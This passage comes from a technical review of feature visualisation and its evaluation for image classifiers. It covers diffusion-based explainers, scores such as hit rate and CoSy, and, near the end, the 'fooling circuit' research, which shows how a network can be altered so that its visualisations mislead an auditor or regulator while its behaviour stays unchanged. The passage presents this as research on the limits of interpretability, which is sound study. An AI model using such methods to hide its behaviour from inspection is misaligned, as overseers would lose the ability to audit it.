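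The search produces a prompt that can generate any number of images, so a viewer can check which features recur. However, Pennisi and colleagues report that, depending on the seed, the search sometimes stops at a poor local optimum and the images are unclear.

For a hidden feature that contributes to several classes, they also use a combined loss, CE(G(z, t), y) − a(G(z, t)), again averaged over noise. Minimizing this loss favors images that activate the feature and that the classifier assigns to class y. Units differ in scale and the loss has no weight to balance its two terms, so the activation term may dominate for some units and the class term for others.

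Pennisi and colleagues argue that the older GAN-style generator can hide what a classifier relies on, because it can only produce the kinds of images it was trained on. For CaffeNet's "ostrich" output, the older method produced ostriches, while DiffExplainer produced an image dominated by an ostrich's legs. (They make the same argument about "bee", for which DiffExplainer produced flowers.)

The image of legs suggests that legs are enough to make "ostrich" likely. It is weaker evidence that the classifier ignores the rest of the bird, because cross-entropy is already down to 0.01 when the class has a probability of 99%. Once legs alone reach that probability, adding a body can barely lower the loss.

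### DEXTER: a prompt made of words

A soft prompt can't be read. Pennisi and colleagues tried a variant that selects one real word, and DEXTER, by an overlapping team, makes real words the centre of the method. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The search variable is a single vector of 768 numbers. The method places it in front of a sentence with six blanks: "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___ and ___ and ___ and ___".
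2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, gives each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary a score for each blank.
3. A function called the Gumbel-softmax picks one entry per blank.
4. A matrix of zeros and ones converts each entry from BERT's vocabulary to CLIP's.
5. Stable Diffusion turns the completed sentence into an image, and the target network processes the image. The loss is −a(x) for a hidden unit and −log p for a class, where p is the class's probability.
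6. The gradient passes back through all these stages and updates the 768 numbers. Nothing else changes.

The search needs the Gumbel-softmax because choosing the highest-scoring word gives no useful gradient. A small change in the scores usually leaves the choice the same. The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores before choosing a word, and uses the smooth softmax probabilities to compute the gradient. Suppose "sea", "lake" and "fence" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their softmax probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the noise makes the search try each word about that often.

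Some entries in BERT's vocabulary have no counterpart in CLIP's. The matrix maps these to zeros, which give the image generator no meaningful input, so the search comes to avoid them.

#### The word-prediction loss

The path from the classifier back to the 768 numbers is long, and Carnemolla and colleagues found that the gradient arriving at the end was often too small for the search to converge. They added an auxiliary loss with a much shorter path. For each blank, the method remembers the word that has worked best so far, y_i, and rewards BERT for predicting it:

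L = Σ_k l(n_k) − Σ_i log s_i(y_i)

The first sum is the loss from the target units, and s_i(y_i) is the probability that BERT assigns to the remembered word for blank i. The gradient of the second sum only has to pass through BERT.

The search replaces the remembered word when another word has a lower average loss over all the times the search has tried it. Averaging makes the search less likely to switch words because one image happened to have a low loss. For example, if the remembered word has a loss of 1.0 and another word has had losses of 2.0 and 0.4, the other word's average is 1.2, so the search keeps the remembered word. Averaging doesn't help the first time the search tries a word, because the average is then based on only one image.

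The auxiliary loss adds no new information about the unit. It makes the search return to its best earlier candidates, which helps if those candidates are good and could hinder the search if they are not.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested its effect on 30 ImageNet classes. Human annotators had labelled all five of the most important features as spurious, meaning incidental to the object, for 15 classes and as core for the other 15. The researchers generated 100 images per class and measured the *hit rate*, the percentage of images that activated the intended class.

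| Prompt | Auxiliary loss | Spurious classes | Core classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | no | 11.13 | 36.33 | 23.73 |
| One word | yes | 34.00 | 53.86 | 43.93 |
| Several words | no | 15.53 | 8.13 | 11.83 |
| Several words | yes | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

Adding words to the prompt without the auxiliary loss made the results worse overall, and the decline came entirely from the core classes. A longer prompt can describe more, but the search must choose several words at once from a weak signal. With the auxiliary loss, the longer prompt was much better than a single word.

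The difference between 11.83 and 75.43 is large, but the results vary greatly between classes. The standard deviation across classes is about 23 in both cases, and some classes reached 100 hits while others reached about 20. These deviations don't show how much the result for one class would change with another seed.

A smaller test, on eight classes, varied the number of adjustable vectors in front of the sentence. One vector gave an average of 87.75 hits, three gave 59.75, five gave 73.75 and ten gave 44.50. Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that extra vectors make the search less stable. The overall trend supports them, but five vectors scored higher than three, which suggests that eight classes are too few to measure the trend precisely.

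They also tested whether a misleading initial prompt would affect the outcome, for example by starting the search for "tiger" with a prompt containing "lion". The search still recovered features relevant to the intended class.

These tests all concern class outputs. Carnemolla and colleagues used the one-word version for hidden features, so the best result in the table does not measure how well DEXTER explains them.

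### DiG-IN: changing the latent itself

DiG-IN gives the search more control over the generator. It changes the starting latent z_T, the text vectors C_t, and the *null text* ∅_t, which stands for an empty prompt. Stable Diffusion normally predicts the noise both with the prompt and with the null text, and combines the predictions to strengthen the prompt's effect. DiG-IN uses separate text vectors and null text at each step, so the prompt can change while the image is forming. For a hidden unit, the goal is to maximise

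a( D( z_0(z_T, C_1…C_T, ∅_1…∅_T) ) )

where z_0 is the clean latent at the end.

DiffExplainer averages over the starting noise because its prompt should work with any noise. DiG-IN optimises the noise along with everything else, so its result is one image, and the final text vectors might produce something quite different with different starting noise.

The starting point matters in such a large search, and DiG-IN uses real images to choose it. A vision-language model lists the objects in the training images that most activate the unit. Stable Diffusion then generates photographs of each object, and the search starts from the object whose photographs have the highest average activation. This gives the search a good start but makes the explanation depend on the natural exemplars. DEXTER, in contrast, needs no dataset.

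Augustin and colleagues applied the method to neurons in a classifier's last hidden layer. Four of the neurons responded to water, and the optimised images showed a different kind of water for each. None of the four responded strongly to the images made for the others, which is a useful check that each image is specific to its neuron.

DiG-IN can also edit a photograph. It finds a latent and null text that reproduce the photograph, then raises or lowers the neuron's activation while a penalty discourages changes to the main object. In one example, the photograph showed a fiddler crab, and earlier researchers had labelled the neuron as spurious for that class. Raising the neuron's activation strengthened the sandy background, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab barely changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. Such a pair of images isolates the effect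 of the sand better than a single image of a crab on a beach.

The earlier method of directly changing pixels activated these neurons more strongly, but mostly through artificial patterns. It also usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the class.

The same framework can compare two classifiers by searching for an image that maximises the difference between their probabilities for a class. In one comparison, one of the classifiers was a CLIP model, which classifies images by comparing them with the text of class names. For "wooden spoon", the search produced a spoon on a wooden table, which CLIP classified as a wooden spoon and the other classifier did not. Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs of spoons on wooden tables, and CLIP misclassified these too. Few studies check generated images against real ones, although this check gives the most direct evidence that the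 behaviour is not limited to images from the generator.

### What words, continuous prompts and latents can express

The methods differ greatly in how much the search can change. The figures below for DiffExplainer and DiG-IN assume the dimensions of the first version of Stable Diffusion.

| Method | What the search changes | How many numbers | Readable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-style generator | image code | 4,096 | no |
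| DEXTER | vector that selects words | 768 | yes |
| DiffExplainer | vectors in place of words | 768 per vector | no |
| DiG-IN | starting latent, and text vectors at every step | 16,384, plus 118,272 per step | no |

With 20 steps, DiG-IN would adjust over two million numbers, more than the 150,528 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to how tightly a method constrains the image. DiG-IN's images stay realistic because the generator rarely produces static, whatever its inputs.

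Of these methods, DEXTER can pass the least information from the unit to the image. Six words from a vocabulary of 30,522 can carry at most about 89 bits (six times the base-2 logarithm of 30,522), and everything else in the image comes from Stable Diffusion and the random noise. Zhou and colleagues describe text prompts in general as an *information bottleneck* for this reason. If two units lead to the same prompt, the generated images can't show how the units differ.

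Limiting the prompt to six words also has advantages. Six words can't encode static, and a person can read them without having to interpret a picture. Carnemolla and colleagues give an example from Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER found the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. None of these words refers to a bird. Words are enough here because the classifier relies on backgrounds that have common names.

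Words would be less useful for the four water neurons, since "water" describes all of them. A soft prompt is a middle option between the two extremes. It can express a texture or colour that has no exact name, but only if the text encoder and the diffusion model respond consistently to that vector. Carnemolla and colleagues compared images for hidden features and found that DiffExplainer captured shapes, colours and textures well but often converged on abstract patterns, while DEXTER's images more often showed recognisable things. The better method depends on the unit. An abstract pattern may be the more accurate explanation for a unit that detects stripes.

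### Sampling images without a prompt

EnergyDPS, by Zhou and colleagues, removes the text bottleneck by letting the unit guide the diffusion process directly. It is the method that did best in their small comparison with MACO and DiffExplainer. Its goal is a distribution of images instead of a single best image. Among all distributions with an average activation of at least m, Zhou and colleagues look for the one closest to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The solution is

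q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β a(x))

where β is larger for a more demanding target m.

Suppose the unit's activation is 0 for 90% of natural images, 2 for 9% and 4 for 1%. With β = 1, these shares become about 43%, 31% and 26%. With β = 2, they become about 3%, 14% and 84%. Raising β thus makes strongly activating images more common without a sharp cut-off.

Zhou and colleagues contrast this with keeping every image above a threshold, as a dataset search in effect does. With a threshold of 1, nine of every ten images kept in the example would have an activation of 2, so most of the evidence would come from images that only just qualify. Moving the threshold slightly could also replace many of the images. They compared the two approaches on a two-dimensional toy problem, with both set to give an average score of 7. The threshold gave a distribution at a distance of 0.62 from the original, and their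 solution gave 0.51, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

The proof that q is the closest distribution applies to the ideal p. In practice, a trained diffusion model approximates p, and the gradient of the unit's activation guides its denoising steps. The images therefore still reflect the model's biases in style and composition, and omitting the prompt removes only the restriction that text imposes.

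### Shaping the latent space in advance

*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for each image with one round of training for each target. Its method, Vis-Lens, was designed mainly for regions of the human brain but also works on artificial units. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a latent z and is trained to keep the latents close to a chosen distribution. The inputs are CLIP's vectors for real images, and the target's standardised response r to each image is known.

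Training pulls an image's latent towards a centre μ_pos if the response r is positive, and towards a different centre, μ_neg, otherwise. The permitted spread is λ/|r|, so the latents of images with stronger responses tend to lie closer to their centre. With λ = 1, for example, an image with a response of 4 has a spread of 0.25, and one with a response of 0.5 has a spread of 2.

To create a new image, Vis-Lens takes the latent of an existing image and moves it towards the chosen centre:

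z′ = α μ_pos + (1 − α) z

It then converts z′ back into a CLIP vector, from which Stable Diffusion makes an image. This doesn't require gradient ascent. At α = 1, the strongest setting, z drops out of the formula, so every starting image leads to the same CLIP vector and only the diffusion noise can make the results differ. Having only one vector could be a problem for a multifaceted unit.

Zhao and colleagues compared Vis-Lens mainly with BrainACTIV, which finds one direction in CLIP's space and moves images forwards or backwards along it. They tested seven brain regions and used a separate model to predict the responses. Vis-Lens was better at increasing the response in three regions, BrainACTIV was better in three, and they tied in one. Vis-Lens was better at decreasing the response in all seven. This supports using separate centres for high and low responses, but it is weak evidence about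 activation maximisation, where the methods were about equal.

For artificial networks, Zhao and colleagues compared Vis-Lens with BrainACTIV only on example units from the middle of two networks, SimCLR and a vision transformer. Vis-Lens produced higher activations in these examples, but they acknowledge that the transformer unit's concept remained ambiguous. They also compared Vis-Lens with a standard variational autoencoder on ImageNet images, and report that Vis-Lens changed the units' activations more while preserving unrelated features. They did not test DiffExplainer, DEXTER or any of the direct methods.

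### Explaining units inside a diffusion model

The generator can itself be the target network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) visualises units inside Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a method called latent visualization by optimization (LVO). LVO runs gradient ascent on an image's latent and decodes the latent only at the end. Including the decoder in the search would have made it about ten times slower and added checkerboard patterns to the gradient.

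A diffusion model runs at many noise levels, and the same unit may play different roles at each. Szokalski and Modrzejewski find up to three time steps at which the unit is most often among the 20 most active, and make separate images for each. The network expects a noisy latent at these steps, so LVO can add the appropriate amount of noise before each pass:

z_noisy = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t is the proportion of signal at step t, and ε is new random noise each time. This helped some units and harmed others, so they tried with and without it and reported the better result.

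The latent also needs its own penalties, because the decoder was trained mostly on values between −3 and 3 and gives oversaturated colours outside that range. One penalty is the average of max(|z| − 3, 0)², where a value of 2 adds 0 to the sum being averaged and a value of 4 adds 1. Another keeps the mean and standard deviation of the latent near 0 and 1. Even with such measures, starting from random noise always failed, so LVO starts from an image that the diffusion model makes while the researchers artificially amplify the unit.

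They compared raw channels with sparse-autoencoder features from the same layer. The images generated for one raw channel showed a mixture of eyes, paws, feathers and fur. Those for one sparse-autoencoder feature showed diagonal strokes from top left to bottom right, with every seed and at every time step. The dataset images that activated this feature shared the diagonal composition but no object or texture. That composition would have been hard to notice from the dataset images alone, and hard to express in a short list of nouns.

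Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the difference between the two kinds of unit to the sparse autoencoder. But they tuned the penalties separately for each kind, so the settings may account for part of the difference. They also describe the raw channels' images as adversarial, noting that one channel reached an activation of 14.3, when its normal range is 3 to 5. The diagonal feature reached 10.6, similarly far above its normal maximum of 3 to 4, so the activations don't explain why one image was clear and the other was not.

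They do all their evaluation by eye. They compare LVO with dataset images and with the effect of amplifying a feature, but not with another activation maximisation method. DiffExplainer and DEXTER would need changes to serve as baselines, because they were designed for networks that take a finished image as input, while these units also depend on the time step and the noise.

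## Scores based on the neuron's own response

Running the finished image through the target network and recording the unit's activation is a more objective test than judging by eye. The search already computes this activation, so the test needs almost no extra computation, and it doesn't depend on a second network that might respond to the image differently. But most of these methods try to raise this same activation, so it is limited evidence of an explanation's quality.

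### Raw activation

The simplest score for n generated images is the unit's average activation on them, (1/n) Σ a(x_i). This works for comparing two methods on one unit, but not for averaging over several units, because the scale of each unit's output is arbitrary.

Many networks use the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network gives the same predictions for every image, but the unit's activation is ten times as large.

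The following invented example shows how this distorts an average.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest photograph | 4 | 40 | 22 |
| Method 1 | 8 | 40 | 24 |
| Method 2 | 4 | 48 | 26 |

Method 2 has the higher average, but unit B dominates that average only because its activations are larger. Compared with the strongest photograph for each unit, Method 1 doubled the activation of unit A, while Method 2's best result was a 20% increase for unit B.

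A network's logits share a scale because the softmax compares them all, but they have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but turns logits of 10 and 20 into 20 and 30, so it means little to describe one logit as twice another.

For a convolutional channel, the score also depends on how the researcher reduces the activation map to one number. Suppose a channel detects ears. A photograph with one ear gives the values 0, 0, 8 and 0 at four positions, and a generated image full of faint ears gives 6, 6, 6 and 6. The generated image has three times the photograph's average activation but a lower maximum. Averaging over positions therefore gives higher scores to the repeated fragments that direct methods tend to produce.

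### Activation and realism in MACO's ablation

A higher activation may come with a worse image, even for a single network and a fixed set of classes. Fel and colleagues removed the parts of MACO one after another and measured the results on FlexiViT. The table gives the average logit and the FID, a distance between the generated images and real ones (lower means more alike).

| Version | Average logit | FID |
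|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| without the transparency mask | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| also without crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| also without noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Removing the crops and then the noise more than doubled the logit, while the FID rose from about 208 to 324.5. The Fourier method with all its transformations switched off would rank first among these versions on activation alone.

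Part of the increase may occur because, without crops, the search no longer has to put evidence for the class in every part of the image.

The trade-off between activation and realism that Fel and colleagues describe as inherent doesn't hold between all methods. In their table, the full version of MACO has both a higher logit and a lower FID than the full Fourier method. The trade-off appears when one method gains activation by giving up a constraint. MACO's advantage depends on its transformations. Without any, it did slightly worse than the Fourier method on both the logit and FID, despite its fixed magnitudes.

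Anyone can raise the activation by weakening the constraints, so a table of activations needs a second measure. The most realistic version still may not be the one that explains FlexiViT best.

### Activation relative to natural exemplars

One way to put units on a common scale is to compare the generated input with the unit's natural exemplars. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) defines two such scores for a related problem, finding a short text that activates a language model feature. The features come from sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and the exemplars are passages from a text dataset. The strongest passages usually reach much higher activations in later layers, so an average of raw activations would mostly reflect those layers.

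Let e₁ to e₁₅ be the activations of the 15 strongest exemplars, from highest to lowest, after removing duplicates. The scores for a generated input x are

activation ratio = a(x) / e₁

activation rank = 1 + the number of exemplars with e_i > a(x)

A ratio above 1 means that x activates the feature more than any exemplar does. The rank ranges from 1, when x's activation exceeds those of all 15 exemplars, to 16, when it exceeds none. The following example uses two invented units.

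| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest exemplars | 20, 18, 17, 16, 15, … | 50, 30, 29, 28, 27, … |
| Generated input | 16.5 | 31 |
| Activation ratio | 16.5/20 = 0.83 | 31/50 = 0.62 |
| Activation rank | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Which search was more successful depends on the score. Unit B has one unusually strong exemplar, which lowers the ratio but counts only once in the rank. However, the rank doesn't show how far the generated input falls short of the exemplars above it.

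Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 10 changes neither score. Adding 10 to all of them changes the ratio but not the rank, so the rank is the safer choice for logits.

Cardoso and colleagues also count how often one method reaches a higher activation than another, which avoids the problem of scale. Their method beat greedy coordinate gradient, an older method that replaces one piece of text at a time, on 70.4% of 486 features. This count treats narrow and large wins the same.

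#### What carries over to images

Both formulas use only activations, so they work for any vision unit as long as the researcher has a dataset of photographs. The researcher must use the same pooling for the photographs and the generated images. The researcher should also name the dataset, because a search through a million photographs will usually find a stronger exemplar than a search through 50,000, and the same generated image then gets a lower ratio.

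It is harder to interpret a high ratio the same way for images. In a test on 60 features, Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters how clearly each generated text showed the feature's pattern. For texts generated by greedy coordinate gradient, ratings correlated with activation at 0.645. The great majority of texts with a ratio above 1 were interpretable, even though the method usually produces strings of unrelated word fragments.

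Images probably behave differently from text because a search can make many tiny changes to an image that add up, while a text of ten word pieces leaves little room for such changes. Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualised two units inside Stable Diffusion. Both reached around three times their normal activations, but only one gave a clear picture.

For images, a low ratio is more informative than a high one. A ratio of 0.5 means the search did worse than looking through the dataset. A ratio of 3 means the image is outside the unit's usual range, where it may be a clearer version of the feature or an adversarial pattern. Zhou and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by comparing methods at roughly the exemplars' activation level.

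### Hit rate

For class outputs, the hit rate always lies between 0% and 100%, so averaging it over classes does not give extra weight to classes with large logits.

The hit rate doesn't measure how decisive each prediction is. In a network with 1,000 classes, an image whose intended class has a probability of only 5% is a hit if every other class has a lower probability, and it counts as much as an image whose intended class has a probability of 99%. The hit rate also can't distinguish between methods that all reach 100%.

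*DEXTER* compares four ways to write a prompt, using the same 30 ImageNet classes as the test of the word-prediction loss. Stable Diffusion made 100 images from each prompt, and the target network, RobustResNet50, classified them. The table gives the average hits per 100 images.

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A picture of a" and the class name | 43.06 | 86.40 | 64.73 |
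| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 | 59.87 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.20 | 47.66 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

(The two groups have 15 classes each, so the overall figure for DiffExplainer should be 40.43. One of its three numbers is probably a slip.)

The 39.83 in the DiffExplainer row comes from images that Carnemolla and colleagues generated by giving Stable Diffusion captions instead of the soft prompts that DiffExplainer optimises. A caption loses anything in the soft prompt that ordinary words don't capture, such as a texture with no name, so DiffExplainer's own images might activate the classes more or less often.

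A bare class name, with no search, beat those captions by about 25 points. On the core classes it scored 86.40, nearly as high as DEXTER's 87.86. That gap is about as large as the change in DEXTER's overall average, from 75.4 to 76.8, when its search started from a misleading word. DEXTER's advantage comes almost entirely from the spurious classes, where it led by 20 points.

The class name's success also shows why a high hit rate isn't enough to explain a neuron. "A picture of a lion" contains no information about RobustResNet50. It would produce the same lions whichever classifier was being explained, and most good classifiers would recognise them.

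A low hit rate is also ambiguous, because the image generator can cause it. Prompting with the class name alone gave no hits for "hockey puck". The classifier may predict "puck" only when the image includes a rink and players, or Stable Diffusion may not draw a hockey puck from that prompt.

#### Adding one cue to the class name

Another experiment in *DEXTER* partly deals with this problem by keeping the class name in both prompts. DEXTER has a language model write a report on each class from captions of the generated images. Carnemolla and colleagues added the most important visual cue from each report to the class-name prompt and measured the hit rate again.

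The average rose from 64.73 to 81.06, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about 7 to 25 points. Twenty of the 30 classes improved, and seven stayed at 100. The largest decline was 17 points, for "rifle" with the cue "individuals in dark clothing". The class name with one cue scored higher than DEXTER's own optimised prompts, which averaged 75.43.

Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that the cues reflect what the classifier uses. The experiment supports this better than the plain comparison of prompts does, because the increase in hits measures what the cue adds to the class name. But a cue can also help the generator draw the right object. For hockey pucks, hits rose from 0 to 79, and some of that gain could come from telling Stable Diffusion what kind of puck to draw.

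The random noise used to make the images had little effect on the counts. For each of eight classes, three sets of 100 images made from the same DEXTER prompt gave counts with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 hits. This test reused the finished prompts, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change if the prompt search ran again.

### CoSy: comparing the response with control images

A hidden unit has no intended class, so it has no hit rate. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, developed a score that works for both hidden units and class outputs by comparing two sets of images. They designed it for explanations in words, such as "dogs' ears", and it has three steps:

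1. A text-to-image model generates m images from the explanation.
2. The target network processes these images and n control images, which are photographs of many different things. This gives two lists of activations, A₁ for the generated images and A₀ for the controls. If the unit has a map of values, its activation is the average over positions.
3. A formula measures how much higher the activations in A₁ are than those in A₀.

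Kopf and colleagues use two formulas. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the share of all pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation:

AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n · m), for a in A₀ and b in A₁

An AUC of 1 means that every generated image beats every control, and 0.5 is what random images would give. The mean activation difference (MAD) measures the size of the gap:

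MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / (standard deviation of A₀)

Suppose the control activations are 1, 3 and 5, and the generated images' activations are 4 and 10. The 4 is higher than two of the controls and the 10 is higher than all three, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The controls have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images have a mean of 7, so the MAD is (7 − 3)/2 = 2.

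If the 10 were 100 instead, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the MAD would be 24.5. The AUC is stable when there are outliers, while the MAD measures how strongly the images activate the unit. Neither changes if we multiply all the unit's activations by 10 or add 10 to them, so unlike raw activations, they don't depend on the unit's scale or zero point.

#### Does the score recognise a correct explanation?

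Class outputs have known labels, so Kopf and colleagues could compare correct explanations with random ones. They used 50 class outputs from each of four networks.

| Network | AUC, correct | AUC, random | MAD, correct | MAD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

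The score clearly separates correct labels from random ones. This is a fairly easy test, because a random label is usually completely wrong, while an explanation of a hidden unit is more likely to be partly right. The MAD also depends on the network. In the table, correct labels have a MAD about twice as high in the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, as in ResNet18, though the AUC is almost the same, so a MAD of 7 would be typical for one network and low for another.

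The method relies on the network responding to generated images much as it does to photographs. Kopf and colleagues tested this for 50 classes and found that generated images produced slightly higher activations, but the difference was small compared with the variation. How closely the images resembled real ones depended more on the wording of the prompt. Asking for a close-up worked well for objects, and a general phrase such as "photo of" worked better for scenes. A correct explanation could therefore score badly because the generated images depict it poorly.

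CoSy also doesn't test whether an explanation covers everything that activates the neuron. For example, the explanation "burrito" is incomplete for the ResNet50 channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies. But if 2% of the control images show dogs, this explanation can still have an AUC of 0.98, even if every one of those dogs activates the channel more than any burrito does.

Some methods come close to optimising this score directly. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that CoSy generates its test images in much the same way as LINE. LINE searches for a phrase whose generated images have a high average activation, which is the first term in the MAD. A high CoSy score therefore shows that LINE's search succeeded, but it is weaker evidence that the phrase describes the unit well than the same score for a method that never used generated images.

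#### Using the formulas for feature visualisations

Görgün and colleagues reuse the AUC and MAD to evaluate VITAL on hidden neurons. They replace the images generated from text with feature visualisations, then compare the neuron's response to these with its response to real images.

This changes what the formulas measure. In CoSy, an explanation must be put into words and then drawn by an ordinary text-to-image model, which keeps the activations close to those of photographs. A direct method has no such restriction. Suppose the control images have a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the strongest photographs reach about 4. Those photographs have a MAD of about 3, while a patch of adversarial static with an activation of 14 has a MAD of 13 and a perfect AUC.

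For a feature visualisation, the MAD is thus another form of normalised activation, with the same weakness as the activation ratio. Reporting the MAD of the natural exemplars too would at least show when a method's images push the unit's activation outside its usual range.

### Images that activate a unit but do not explain it

All these scores rely on the assumption that an image that strongly activates a unit indicates how the unit responds to ordinary images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that this assumption can fail completely. They altered networks so that the feature visualisations changed while the behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same.

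#### The fooling circuit

Suppose a network has a "feather" output F and a "donut" output D. Geirhos and colleagues add a small classifier E that looks at the input and gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualisation. They then replace the feather output with a new unit A, which works as follows:

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

Here k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a feature visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. With k = 100, for example, a photograph of a feather with F = 8 and D = 1 gives 0 + 8 = 8.

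Activation maximisation starts from random noise, which E detects as artificial, so E is 0 and the gradient comes only from D. The image still looks artificial at each later step, so E stays at 0 and the search for a feather produces a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues trained E on about 1.3 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of the search. It was right on 99.49% of new images. They then used the circuit for every class output of GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), so that each output's visualisation showed a different class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a visualisation show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a fixed pattern.

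No score based only on the unit's response to the image can detect the problem, because the donut image activates the altered feather unit. The image would have a high raw activation, activation ratio and MAD. When every class output has such a circuit, the network also classifies the donut as a feather, which counts as a hit.

#### A version without a classifier

The same paper describes a method that doesn't need E. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each unit's output in one layer of a ResNet50, with a bias low enough that the term was zero for every natural image they tested. Feature visualisations usually produce much higher activations than photographs, high enough to switch the term on, and the term then controls the search. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

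This second construction depends on the visualisations producing activations above the natural range. An image with an activation ratio of about 1 would probably leave the extra term at zero, which is another reason to prefer comparisons at natural activations. A diffusion explainer may also be harder to fool with the original circuit, because the target network only sees finished, realistic images. But someone who knew which explainer an auditor would use could train E on that explainer's images.

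Few people have a reason to alter a network in this way. Geirhos and colleagues mention a company that wants to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, but they present the circuits mainly as a proof of concept.

#### A check for ordinary networks

To find out whether unaltered networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a visualisation activates the same units on its way through the network as photographs of the same class do. They used the Fourier method on GoogLeNet's class outputs. At each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images, and compared three kinds of pair:

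- two photographs of the same class, with average correlation ρ_same
- photographs of different classes, ρ_diff
- a visualisation and a photograph of its class, ρ_vis

The score for the layer is then

(ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

The score is 1 if the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of unrelated classes do. For example, if ρ_same is 0.5, ρ_diff is 0.4 and ρ_vis is 0.42, the score is 0.2.

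The scores were close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, photographs of cats resembled visualisations of cats only about as much as they resembled photographs of flowers or pizzas. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may have different colours and edges from a photograph, but argue that it should at least match the photograph in the layers that respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

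That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Photographs of one class often share a background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes, which raises ρ_same. A visualisation that shows only the aeroplane would score lower for leaving out the sky, even if the sky has no effect on the output. The test also covers only one method and one older network. Still, shared backgrounds are unlikely to explain scores near zero across so many layers.

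The check is less useful for comparing different kinds of method. Natural exemplars pass automatically because they are photographs. VITAL would have an advantage because it matches the features of real images at several layers. A diffusion model prompted with only the class name would probably pass too, although its images contain no information about the target network. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient.

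#### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on how well we can predict a unit's activation for any other image when we know only which images give it its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are.

Two units might respond to brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an activation of 0 for a black image and 10 for a white one. The first stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 10. The second rises steadily to 10 at a brightness of 0.5, then stays there. Although their extremes are the same, a grey image with a brightness of 0.5 gives 0 for the first and 10 for the second. Guessing 5 for every image is never wrong by more than 5, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for both units.

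The proof covers neural networks in general, and even much simpler functions that only increase. A guarantee is possible with strong extra knowledge. For example, if we know the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, we can tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

This worst-case result shows that some networks would mislead us, but not that trained networks usually do. Geirhos and colleagues leave the typical case as an open problem. The same reasoning applies to a few top exemplars, since two units can respond most strongly to the same photographs and differ on all the others. Images that activate a unit only moderately would help with both problems.

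Related attacks suggest that natural exemplars aren't a safe alternative if someone has tampered with the network. Nanfack and colleagues (2024) changed which photographs activate a unit most without changing its feature visualisations, the reverse of what the fooling circuit does. Bareeva and colleagues (2024) manipulated visualisations by fine-tuning the network, without adding a circuit. Geirhos and colleagues describe that result as consistent with their theory. They recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses about a network and other methods to confirm those hypotheses.

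## Scores for realism and recognisability

An image of static that a classifier labels "bell pepper" passes every test based on that classifier's own response. To reject it, researchers need outside information, which they get from collections of photographs, other classifiers, or CLIP. Some of the resulting scores measure realism, meaning how closely an image resembles a photograph, and others measure recognisability, meaning whether a second model can tell which class the image was made for. A sharp picture of flowers made for the "bee" output is realistic but not recognisable as a bee, while a child's drawing of a bee is recognisable but not realistic.

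Most of these scores need a class name or photographs of the class, so they work for class outputs but not for hidden units.

### Distance from real photographs

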